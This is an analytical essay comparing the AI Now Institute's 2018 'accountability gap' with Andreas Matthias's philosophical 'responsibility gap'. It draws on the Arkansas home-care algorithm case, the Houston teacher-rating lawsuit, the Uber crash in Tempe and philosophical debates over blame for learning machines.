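# The "accountability gap" in AI: the AI Now Institute's 2018 idea and the philosophers' "responsibility gap"

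## What AI Now meant by the accountability gap

An "accountability gap" exists when an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms people who have no effective way to make those who built or used it answer for the harm. The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, featured the phrase prominently in its December 2018 annual report. Philosophers have a related idea, the "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that a learning machine may do harm when no human has enough control over it to deserve the blame. AI Now was mainly concerned with power, while Matthias was mainly concerned with blame, and AI Now's report does not cite him.

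Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong because one intended it, foresaw it or could have prevented it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it, and it can exist without culpability. For example, a manufacturer may owe damages for a faulty product even though everyone in the factory took proper care. A minister may also be accountable for a decision that nobody thinks blameworthy, while a careless engineer may deserve blame but never have to explain what happened.

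Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who founded AI Now and led it in 2018, both had ties to the technology industry. The title page of *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) lists Whittaker under Google as well as the university, and Crawford under Microsoft. *When algorithms go wrong we need more power to fight back* (Vincent, 2018) drew attention to these ties when the report came out. Whittaker was also one of eight core organisers of the walkout by 20,000 Google workers that November, according to an endnote in the report. Both women knew from the inside how the companies worked, and Whittaker, at least, had a personal stake in one of the report's proposed remedies, protection for workers who organise.

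AI Now did not coin the phrase. In 2010 the legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Mireille Hildebrandt, with David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle, used "accountability gap" in writing about electronic agents, software that acts increasingly independently of the people behind it, and asked whether the law should grant such entities rights. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used it in 2013 when discussing weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. These earlier writers attributed the gap to machines acting without a human directing each step. AI Now shifted the emphasis to the companies and agencies involved.

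### Five uses and no definition

The 2018 report uses the phrase "accountability gap" five times but never defines it. The phrase first appears in a list of key issues, where the gap is "growing" and favours those who create and deploy AI "at the expense of those most affected". A later paragraph in the same summary places the gap between those who develop and profit from AI and those most likely to suffer from it. Read literally, this is a claim about who gains and who loses, not about accountability. A company could profit from a system and still have to answer for every mistake, while a charity that earned nothing from its software could refuse all appeals.

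In the third use, Whittaker and colleagues think codes of ethics can help close the gap only if enforceable mechanisms back them. The gap here is the lack of a means of redress. In the fourth, they attribute the gap partly to the incentives that drive fast technical research. The fifth use concerns the pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber killed in Arizona in March 2018. There the phrase becomes "regulatory accountability gap" and means a lack of rules for harms to which a human and a machine both contributed.

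So the meaning shifts from unequal gains and losses to missing redress to missing regulation. Most of these uses fit if the gap is between the power of those who make and deploy AI and the means that the people affected have to hold them to account. Regulation matters because it supplies some of those means, and profit matters because it funds that power. This reading also explains why AI Now still sees a gap when it writes that governments will "ultimately be held responsible" for the failings of systems they buy. AI Now knows whom to hold to account but objects that the people harmed usually can't do it.

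### Seven causes

Whittaker and colleagues name five causes in one sentence of the summary and describe the mechanisms in separate places across the other sixty pages.

AI Now lists a lack of government regulation first. Without rules, no official has the job of checking, and an injured person has no specific breach to point to. Its clearest example is facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union and researchers at Berkeley used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Police were already using the product, and no federal law set standards for its use.

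The second cause is concentration. Very few companies can build AI at scale, and their reach is global. The 2018 report says little about how this weakens accountability, but the usual reasoning is that customers with no alternative have little leverage, and that regulators facing a few very large companies have to rely on them for information.

The third is weak governance inside companies. A board or ethics committee could in principle question a project before it hurts anyone, but in 2018 the questioning came from elsewhere. The public learned through the press about Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-surveillance programme, and Google gave it up after its employees protested. The walkout organisers' demands included an employee representative on the board, but Google agreed only to end forced arbitration in sexual harassment cases.

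The fourth factor is the imbalance of power between companies and the people they serve. The people most exposed to harm commonly can't afford a lawyer, and often lack the information to know they need one. Errors and discrimination tend to show up only as a pattern across many cases, which no single claimant can see.

AI Now illustrates the fifth cause, a cultural divide between engineers and the people their systems affect, with an example from Boston. The city's schools commissioned an algorithm to reset school start times, hoping to improve students' health, cut bus costs and increase racial equity. Its timetable would have given parents with children in both middle and high school widely different hours to manage, and civil rights groups objected that poorer parents could not rearrange their shifts. The city dropped the plan and the superintendent resigned. The case is good evidence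 that designers can misjudge lives unlike their own, but it does little to show an accountability gap, because parents found out in time and their complaints succeeded.

The report's introduction adds two more causes. One is that companies can keep training data, models, code and the business decisions behind them secret, so a person who suspects an error cannot prove it. The other is the pace of research. Academics gain by publishing first, and companies gain by launching quickly and fixing problems later. Developers leave social questions to the legal and policy departments, so the people best placed to foresee a harm never have the task of looking for it.

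These seven causes are of two kinds, which AI Now doesn't distinguish. Haste and the cultural divide make harm more likely, while secrecy, thin regulation and the cost of lawyers make harm harder to contest once it has happened. Only the second group explains the gap in accountability itself.

### The Arkansas home-care case

AI Now's strongest evidence comes from government agencies' use of what it calls automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or shapes official decisions about people, whether or not it learns from data. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, moved to Arkansas in 2008 and joined a state programme that pays for carers at home. A nurse assessed her and allotted 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 a state assessor used new software, and her allotment fell to 32 hours. By AI Now's account, Dobbs got no explanation and no chance to comment or ask for a reassessment.

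The state's nurses had set the hours by professional judgement for about seventeen years, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Court records show that under the new method, Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), software used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers. The department had assigned each tier between six and 81 hours a week. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier, even if they thought the result absurd.

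The algorithm, which Whittaker and colleagues describe as proprietary, fitted on about twenty printed pages, according to The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers, designed it. It sorted some sixty items, such as fever, weight loss and ventilator use, into categories. A layperson would have needed expert help to follow it, but it used fixed rules rather than machine learning. The case counts as an AI case only because the report's definition of "AI", given in an endnote, covers everything from early rule-based systems to deep neural networks.

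The Arkansas Department of Human Services had a reason for the change. It explains on its website that the federal agency overseeing Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme that paid for the care, had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. AI Now mentions only the losses, but the plaintiffs' own figures, which ran to May 2016, showed 47% of recipients losing hours and 43% gaining them. The cuts were severe for those who lost hours. Louella Jones, whose hours fell from 40 to 19, testified that she had sat in soiled clothing and gone without food because she could not prepare a meal.

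Whittaker and colleagues write that Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents poor clients for free, won a ruling that the new programme was "erroneous and unconstitutional", but the records do not support this.

Legal Aid fought in two courts. In the federal case, it represented Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on notice but against her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards. The judge had already declined to block the assessment tool itself, according to the docket on Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* page. Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reported that the department had not given Jacobs an adequate written reason for the cut, but that Legal Aid had failed on its claim that the cut deprived her of property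 without due process. The judgment deals with constitutional and Medicaid claims together, so the ruling on notice may have rested partly on constitutional grounds. But that ruling concerned what the state had told Jacobs, and it left the formula in place.

The state case was decided on administrative procedure. Arkansas law requires agencies to tell the public the substance of a rule before adopting it. One of the department's directors admitted in court that its formal notice never mentioned RUGs, and a letter to recipients in December 2015 said, "You will continue to receive the same services". In November 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting seven plaintiffs. Dobbs was not among them, but one of the seven, Bradley Ledgerwood, had lost the same number of hours. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the formula for everyone until the department adopted it properly.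 Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people were in the programme.

Despite the ban, the department adopted an emergency rule and kept using the formula. The trial judge held it in contempt, but according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the state supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two. A new permanent rule took effect on 1 October 2018, two months before AI Now's report appeared. The trial judge found that the department had adopted this rule correctly and lifted the ban, and in 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed what remained of the case as moot.

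"Erroneous" is better supported as a description of the software than of what any court decided. The Markup (2020) reported that during the litigation, advocates discovered that the vendor had made a mistake in implementing the tool, and several people had lost hours because of errors. Without a lawsuit, this would probably have stayed hidden. But the decisions above rest on inadequate notice, not on calculation errors.

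The claim that recipients had no meaningful way to contest a cut also needs adjusting. Ledgerwood appealed to a hearing officer, kept his 56 hours in the meantime, and won in June 2016, again because the state's written explanation was inadequate. But the hearing could not change the formula, so, as Tech Policy Press points out about such hearings, the next person would have to appeal against the same algorithm. This limit seems a better argument for AI Now's thesis than the one it made. Arkansas had built its appeals around the judgement of individual nurses, and then took that judgement away. The lawsuit did not settle matters for good either. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the lawyers' own account of what followed, a simpler algorithmic system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost it before they could appeal.

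### The Houston teachers

The Houston case is shorter and fits the diagnosis more closely, because here secrecy did most of the work. In 2011 the city's school district licensed software from the SAS Institute, a company in North Carolina, that rated teachers by comparing their students' test results with the state average, as Courthouse News described it. The scores counted heavily in evaluations, and a teacher could lose a job over them. According to court

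 records in Arkansas, the department there had at least set the hours for each tier itself. In Houston, Education Week (2017) reported, neither the teachers nor the district could see how the vendor calculated the scores or verify their accuracy. Whittaker and colleagues add that teachers who questioned a score heard that they simply had to believe it.

The teachers' union sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas treated the use of private algorithms to dismiss teachers as a new question for the region's federal courts. According to the National Education Policy Center's summary, the judge found that the teachers had legitimate due process claims. This was not a finding that the district had violated the Constitution, so AI Now was accurate in saying that the use of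 the system "could run afoul" of due process. The district settled before trial in October 2017, agreeing to stop using the software and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

In both cases, secrecy, unequal resources and public agencies' adoption of software without a working way to challenge it explain the gap far better than concentration in the AI industry does. A research coalition designed one system and a statistics company designed the other, and neither system required resources on Google's scale.

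### Remedies

The report's ten recommendations follow its list of causes fairly closely. To address limited regulation, Whittaker and colleagues want governments to give existing agencies more power to audit and monitor AI, each in its own field. Their models are the American regulators of aviation and road safety. They reject a national AI safety body, arguing that it would struggle to master the different hazards and regulatory histories of health, education, criminal justice and welfare.

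The Arkansas case is awkward for this proposal. A sector regulator with long experience of Medicaid had approved the programme, expecting an objective tool, and its expertise did not lead it to stop the formula. AI Now could fairly reply that it also asked for stronger audit powers, and an audit of the vendor's work might well have caught the coding errors. But an agency that wants consistency or savings from software may not be eager to look for faults in it.

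The AI Now Report 2018 recommends that vendors waive trade-secret claims over software they sell to government, and that public bodies demand the waiver before signing a contract. The timing is sensible because an agency has the most leverage before it buys. The waiver would have addressed the main problem in Houston, but it would have helped less in Arkansas, where the main legal failure was that the state itself didn't announce the change.

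AI Now argues for protecting whistleblowers because the public learned of Project Maven and of Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, from insiders who talked to journalists. It wants workers to have the right to know what they are building and to refuse to work on it without retaliation. These protections suit large companies whose employees are hard to replace. They help less when the fault is a coding mistake that no insider has noticed, as in Arkansas.

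The cases strongly support AI Now's view that money for litigation and organising addresses the imbalance of power. Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in fees for the federal case alone, which concerned one woman's care, and Davis reported that the judge awarded half. Few people who depend on Medicaid could pay such a bill.

### How far the evidence reaches

Whittaker and colleagues chose their cases because something had gone wrong, and often because somebody had sued. Such cases can show that people fall into the gap and how it happens, but not how often, because an agency whose software gives clear reasons and whose appeals work would rarely make the news or reach a courtroom. Whittaker and colleagues also say that they concentrate on the United States, and much of what they describe depends on American programs and law, from Medicaid to the Fourteenth Amendment. The gap may be narrower or wider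 in countries with different administrative law.

The weakest part of AI Now's argument is its claim that the accountability gap was growing. Showing growth would require measuring something at two dates, such as the share of people who receive reasons when software cuts their benefits, or the share of appeals that lead an agency to correct the software. The report has no such measurements. It relies on the scandals of 2018, which are ambiguous evidence because harm becomes a scandal only when a journalist, a lawyer or an employee exposes it. The report also describes how Houston gave up its software, how Google's staff forced the company out of a military contract, and how most judges in the cases AI Now studied put constitutional or civil rights above trade secrecy. It was still reasonable to guess in December 2018 that the use of AI was spreading faster than these checks on it, but AI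 Now had not measured this.

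## The philosophers' responsibility gap

AI Now complained that people like Tammy Dobbs had no effective way to make anyone answer for what had happened to them. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, raised a different problem. If he is right, a court could have every document it asked for and still find nobody who deserved blame for what a machine had done.

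In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. In one of his examples, someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias explains this by who has control. The operator learns from printed or implicit instructions how the product will behave, and this transfers control of it from the maker to the operator.

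Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias would hold no one responsible. Society treats such a loss as an accident and spreads the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance.

He argues that learning machines will make such cases more and more common. His argument has five steps:

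1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Learning machines change the rules they act on while they are in use.
3. Makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control what such a machine will do on a particular occasion.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because they do work that simpler machines cannot do.
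5. Some machines will therefore cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer.

The gap could exist even if society were willing to give up the machines, but society could then close it by banning them. Matthias thinks a ban is unrealistic, and he lists planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis as tasks too complex for simple programs.

In his account, programmers lose control gradually. Those who write every line of a conventional program can inspect and correct it, so they are responsible for its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers have to use tests to infer what it has learned. Reinforcement learning reduces their control further, because the system tries out actions, measures the results and adjusts itself. It may keep doing so after installation, so that even the test results go out of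 date.

### The lift on the 34th floor

Matthias describes a tower with sixteen lifts and ninety floors. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the lift software learns to keep idle lifts waiting there. When the conference ends, the software can find a better arrangement only by trying new ones, some of which will be worse.

Suppose a lift that learns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who therefore misses a business meeting, at considerable cost. Who is responsible?

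Matthias does not discuss the building's operator in this example, but his general rule is that operators take on responsibility along with control. This operator did not control where the lift went, so the rule would excuse them. He reasons similarly about a second Mars rover, which learns to judge terrain from video of ground it has already crossed. If that rover falls into a hole, he argues, the technician is not responsible, because the rover's own software chose the route.

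With the exploding candle, responsibility passed to the maker at this point. But the lift has no defect. It adjusted its own settings after delivery to suit the building's traffic, so Matthias concludes that the maker could not have predicted or prevented the executive's wait. The maker may even be able to prove mathematically that the software will eventually reach the shortest possible overall waiting time, but that proof doesn't rule out long waits for individual passengers like the executive along the way.

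Matthias therefore calls errors "unavoidable features" of reinforcement learning, not flaws in the product. If a conventional lift strands someone, it is probably broken, and an engineer can look for the fault. But a learning lift can strand someone while working as its designers intended, so an investigator will find no misuse or defect.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), he argues that programmers cannot be held responsible for decisions that depend as much on the weapon's experience as on their code, nor can commanders be for targets that their orders did not determine. The weapon is autonomous enough to excuse these people, but not autonomous enough to be blamed itself. It lacks inner states like ours and any way of expressing them that would make moral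 demands on us.

### Testing the premises

Matthias writes in a footnote that he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, and he concludes that the maker can be neither morally responsible nor liable. The conclusion about liability does not follow, since liability does not require culpability. Matthias notes that product liability varies between countries, and that one can still ask who is morally responsible where nobody is liable. If a legislature made the makers of learning lifts pay regardless of fault, the executive could recover the money, and only a gap in culpability would remain.

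In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But it seems to be much the same point. A maker who knows enough to write the warning knows what kind of harm to expect, and an operator who reads it and installs the lift anyway has accepted a known risk. The manual would then pass responsibility to the operator, as Matthias thinks manuals do.

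Whether there is a responsibility gap depends largely on what people must foresee to deserve blame. Matthias requires them to foresee the particular error. He dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, because it guarantees nothing about any one lift. But blame does not normally require that much foresight. A restaurant that leaves chicken out all day is not excused because it cannot predict which customer will fall ill. According to Oimann and Tollon, Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander who cannot control a particular harm from a weapon may still control the risk of it.

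The lift's maker also had more control than Matthias allows. A few lines of conventional code could send a lift to anyone who had waited five minutes, whatever the software had learned. The maker still could not predict where the lifts would go, but half-hour waits would be very rare. In Matthias's own example of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies, the designers likewise made missed cancers highly improbable and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias offers this as an excuse, since the programmer did the best anyone could. But the designers also chose which errors patients would suffer, and one can ask them to defend that choice.

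These objections do not refute the argument entirely. Limits are easier to write for a lift than for a machine in an open setting, where its makers cannot list everything that might go wrong. Matthias imagines a more advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO, which discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Even careful designers might never have thought of galloping, and it seems unfair to blame them for the injury if they tested the robot thoroughly and warned its buyers. Matthias's premises support a responsibility gap in cases like this one, but not the much larger gap he claims.

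### Accidents, old and new

Oimann and Tollon place Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) among those who regard such cases as accidents and the urge to find a culprit as misguided. Matthias's first rover example gives this view some support. If losing a rover in a sandstorm leaves no troubling gap, it is hard to see why losing a self-steering one should.

Matthias could reply that people can live with an occasional accident but may find it harder to accept machines that regularly injure people when nobody is ever at fault. A product also differs from a sandstorm, because a company that sells a learning machine has chosen to expose people to the machine's mistakes and earns money by doing so. This is a good reason to make the company pay for the harm, though not in itself a reason to blame it.

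Peter Königs accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is a problem. Champagne, who questions whether this position is tenable, calls it "Königs' compromise". A more sweeping argument for the same conclusion holds that luck makes no difference to responsibility, because people are responsible only for what they intend, know and choose, and never for how things turn out. On this view, two lift makers who take the same care deserve the same judgement, even if only one of their lifts strands somebody. Nobody is then responsible for what an AI system does, but nobody was ever responsible for where a thrown stone landed either, so the gap is ancient and gives no special reason to avoid AI. To accept this argument, most people would have to stop judging a drunk driver who kills someone more harshly than one who gets home safely.

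Whether the gap is harmless also depends on what people want from responsibility. John Danaher argued in 2016 that humans are innately inclined to want wrongdoers punished, and that robots will leave this desire without a proper target. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that such intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame. His reply is persuasive about punishment, but injured people may also want compensation, an explanation and some assurance that it will not happen again. A gap in blame may do little damage if they can get these without proving fault, but it does a lot of damage if companies refuse them because nobody was at fault.

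### Many hands

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI has not created a new kind of gap, and that the gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible agents, depending on how one understands the agency of AI. The problem of many hands, which is older than machine learning, is the difficulty of finding one responsible person when many people contributed to an outcome. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work for the worry that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any effect. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, likewise traces the responsibility gap partly to the "dilution of agency" in the large teams that design autonomous systems.

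Many hands certainly make the problem worse, but they do not seem to be its only cause. If an inventor designed and built a learning lift alone and ran it in a block of flats she owned, only one person would be involved, but the lift would still learn by making mistakes. If Matthias's argument works at all, it works in this case too.

Oimann and Tollon insist that in a responsibility gap nobody is responsible, which is different from not knowing who is. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes replacing the idea of a gap with two narrower ones: the difficulty of identifying whom to blame, and a misalignment of control. This would suit most real products, because they come from large teams and an outsider may be unable to tell whether nobody is to blame or the person to blame is just hard to identify.

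Holding the company responsible avoids the search for an individual. A company can also know things that no single employee knows, for example if its engineers have the test results and its service department has the complaints. But philosophers dispute whether groups can deserve blame, so blaming the company may replace one disputed gap with another. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that people also appeal to responsibility gaps in debates about governments and corporations.

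### Too many responsible people

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) classes Matthias as a "fatalist", someone who thinks the gap cannot be resolved. This is a little unfair, because Matthias thought that *traditional* ideas of responsibility could not bridge the gap, and he ended by calling for a way to address it in moral practice and legislation. In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Kiener offers an idea of the kind Matthias called for, and concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people.

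Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to give reasons for what he or she did. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he would be treating the parents with contempt if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener therefore concludes that the driver owes them an answer, which may be as short as saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

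This differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay even if they were careful. The lorry driver can escape blame by showing that he took care, but he still has to respond to the parents.

Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan are both answerable, as are the testers, regulators and executives who contributed, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too.

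This leads to a dilemma, because victims cannot in practice question everyone, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people might volunteer to take responsibility, which would allow others to hold them to it without injustice. He also allows that it may be appropriate to approach those with a higher degree of responsibility first. If so, there is a simpler solution, because choosing them is not arbitrary. But ranking them is difficult because theories of causation differ on how much each person contributed.

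A defender of the gap will object that answerability is not blame, and that the gap was a lack of blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where something is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the orbits of the planets, for example, but this is not a gap because nobody needs to be. Once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, he argues, it is unclear why anyone would also need to blame them, unless their answers reveal a fault.

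This seems right about explanations. At the start of his paper, Matthias defined responsibility both as being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked and as being a fit target for attitudes such as resentment. The lift's maker can easily explain why it chose software that learns by trial and error, so the gap concerns resentment far more than explanation. But Kiener's answers may require very little of a manufacturer, which could tell every victim that it did its best and change nothing. Accountability also requires someone who can impose consequences, which answerability alone does not provide.

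### What the philosophers disagree about

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has stalled because its participants rarely say what they take responsibility to be. One view is that certain facts about people, such as how much they knew and controlled, make them responsible, and that others should blame them only if those facts are present. The alternative, which many philosophers find in Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), is that practices of resenting, praising and demanding explanations are what make people responsible. If most people began to blame toddlers, the first view would imply that they were mistaken about what toddlers can do. A follower of Strawson would have to add that blame must also be fitting, to avoid concluding that the new practice made toddlers responsible.

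Sparrow and Himmelreich both start from facts about people, but they disagree about whether a commander has enough control over an autonomous weapon. Evidence about how reliably the weapon behaves could help settle that disagreement. Daniel Tigard, who follows Strawson, denied in 2021 that there is any gap. He argues that people hold one another responsible in many ways and can adapt these practices to new machines. No test of a weapon could settle the disagreement between Tigard and Sparrow, because they disagree about what the test would have to show. Sparrow could fairly reply that the adapted practices may not be just.

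Oimann and Tollon point out a further difficulty for Tigard's position. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are willing to blame robots. If blaming practices make someone responsible, Tigard needs to take seriously the possibility that robots are responsible too.

Kiener's view only partly fits either side, because he bases answerability on facts about causes and duties, as Sparrow might, but does not require control. He can therefore accept much of what Matthias says about the lift and still deny that responsibility is missing. He and Matthias disagree about which kind of responsibility matters.

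Oimann and Tollon go too far in concluding that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility and "not in any advanced technology". By their own account, Sparrow and Himmelreich share a conception of responsibility and still disagree about whether there is a gap. They are more convincing when they complain that researchers keep returning to autonomous weapons and self-driving cars and discuss both in general terms. Whether a maker controlled a risk depends on what it tested, what limits it set and what it already knew about earlier failures.

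## Whether the machine or the institution causes the gap

Matthias and AI Now could look at the same accident and disagree about what was missing. Matthias might conclude that nobody deserved blame. AI Now could easily name the people responsible but would object that the injured person can't make them answer for it.

Each gap can exist without the other. The Arkansas home-care formula was never beyond human control, yet the people who lost hours of care struggled to challenge it. Conversely, a law could close the accountability gap for learning lifts by making their makers explain every failure, compensate stranded passengers and obey an inspector, even if nobody deserved blame for the failures.

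The two ideas conflict when a company says that nobody could have predicted what its machine would do. For Matthias this may be a good excuse. AI Now's account gives a reason to distrust it, because the company usually holds the evidence needed to check the claim. A company that tests its product less will also foresee fewer errors, so a rule that excused every error the maker failed to foresee would reward carelessness. Matthias could avoid this by excusing only the errors that a careful maker would have missed. But somebody would have to find out how careful the maker was, which requires the kind of access that AI Now wanted.

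### Matthias in 2023

AI Now and Matthias each think the gap they describe is widening. Matthias told The Irish Times in 2023 that the responsibility gap was "widening into a responsibility abyss" (*This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*). Neither offered a measurement, though more learning machines will plausibly produce more of the cases Matthias described.

His examples in the interview included Apple's dispute over €13 billion in tax. He also accused the chemical company BASF and others in its industry of holding off rules on long-lasting pollutants, while he himself, he said, would be fined if his car leaked a few drops of oil. He had become more convinced that "AI is not our main problem", and he wanted a sense of accountability that did not exempt large companies and the rich.

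Neither example is a responsibility gap as Matthias defined it in 2004. Apple knew how it had arranged its taxes, and a chemical company knows what it makes. His complaint, like AI Now's, was that known parties seemed to be out of reach. (Apple turned out to be within reach, since the European Union's highest court ruled in 2024 that it had to pay.) He did not withdraw his argument about learning machines, and he said the problem still had no accepted solution. But he now thought that societies had "sleepwalked" into a much bigger gap that AI did not create.

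John Danaher suggested in the same article that a responsibility gap might sometimes be welcome. A machine that decided which patients got a ventilator, for example, could spare doctors the moral burden of a tragic choice. Matthias answered that this would be worse than rolling dice, because dice are random, whereas an AI system's choice rests on American or Chinese ideology and looks impartial only because nobody can see how it was made. Here, too, his concern was with the people behind the machine.

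### Before learning machines

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) summarises four barriers to accountability in computing that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. All four can arise without a machine that learns. The first is the problem of many hands. The second is bugs, which allow makers to treat a failure as an unintended technical error. The third is scapegoating, when people shift the blame to a convenient target, such as the computer. The last is ownership without liability, when companies profit from a system but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

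The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows how the machine and the institution can both contribute to the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Its software had errors, but the testing was also inadequate, the interface badly designed, and the follow-up of accident reports poor. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so she missed the one that mattered. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

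This is good evidence that institutions can produce a gap without machine learning, but it doesn't rule out that machine learning adds to the gap. An AI engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that in traditional software one can say that line 300 of a particular file caused the problem, but that AI systems rarely allow this because they are probabilistic. The Therac-25 case suggests that finding the faulty line doesn't settle who should have caught it, and with a learning system investigators may not even find the fault.

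### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people who discuss "the" responsibility gap are mixing up at least four problems.

- A *culpability gap* arises when people cause harm but have a legitimate excuse, because they could not reasonably have predicted or prevented it. This is Matthias's gap.
- A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis.
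- A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation for what a public agency has decided.
- An *active responsibility gap* concerns the duty to prevent harm in the first place. Engineers, managers or users may not realise that they have this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

AI Now's idea is closest to the public accountability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how officials who dealt with citizens face to face once had wide discretion, and how software moved that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public rarely sees. This is almost exactly what happened to the Arkansas nurses. But AI Now also complained about private companies that make no official decisions, and it wanted redress as well as explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition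 of accountability, which includes the possibility of consequences, but their own short description of the gap mentions only explanation. That description would not cover someone who received a clear account of why the state had cut her care but had no way to reverse the cut, which AI Now would consider a serious gap.

The active responsibility gap covers another part of AI Now's diagnosis, the cultural divide between engineers and the people their systems affect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. She hides nothing and breaks no rules, so transparency would do little to change her.

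The division is useful mainly because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will solve the whole problem. A law that made companies pay regardless of fault would compensate victims but would not make the doctor's software easier to explain. They propose designing for "meaningful human control", which means fitting the whole system, including the people in it, to the relevant human reasons and abilities.

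### The Uber death

One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. AI Now cited the accident as an example of a "regulatory accountability gap".

The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. To avoid braking for false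 alarms, Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency, and relied on the person in the driving seat to act.

Matthias's argument partly applies here. No engineer at Uber could have predicted that the software would misclassify Herzberg on this road. But Uber expected errors of this kind, since it was paying someone to sit in the car and catch them. It had also chosen to switch off Volvo's own braking system. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system working, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. The most important decisions were ordinary engineering and management decisions that people had made before the crash.

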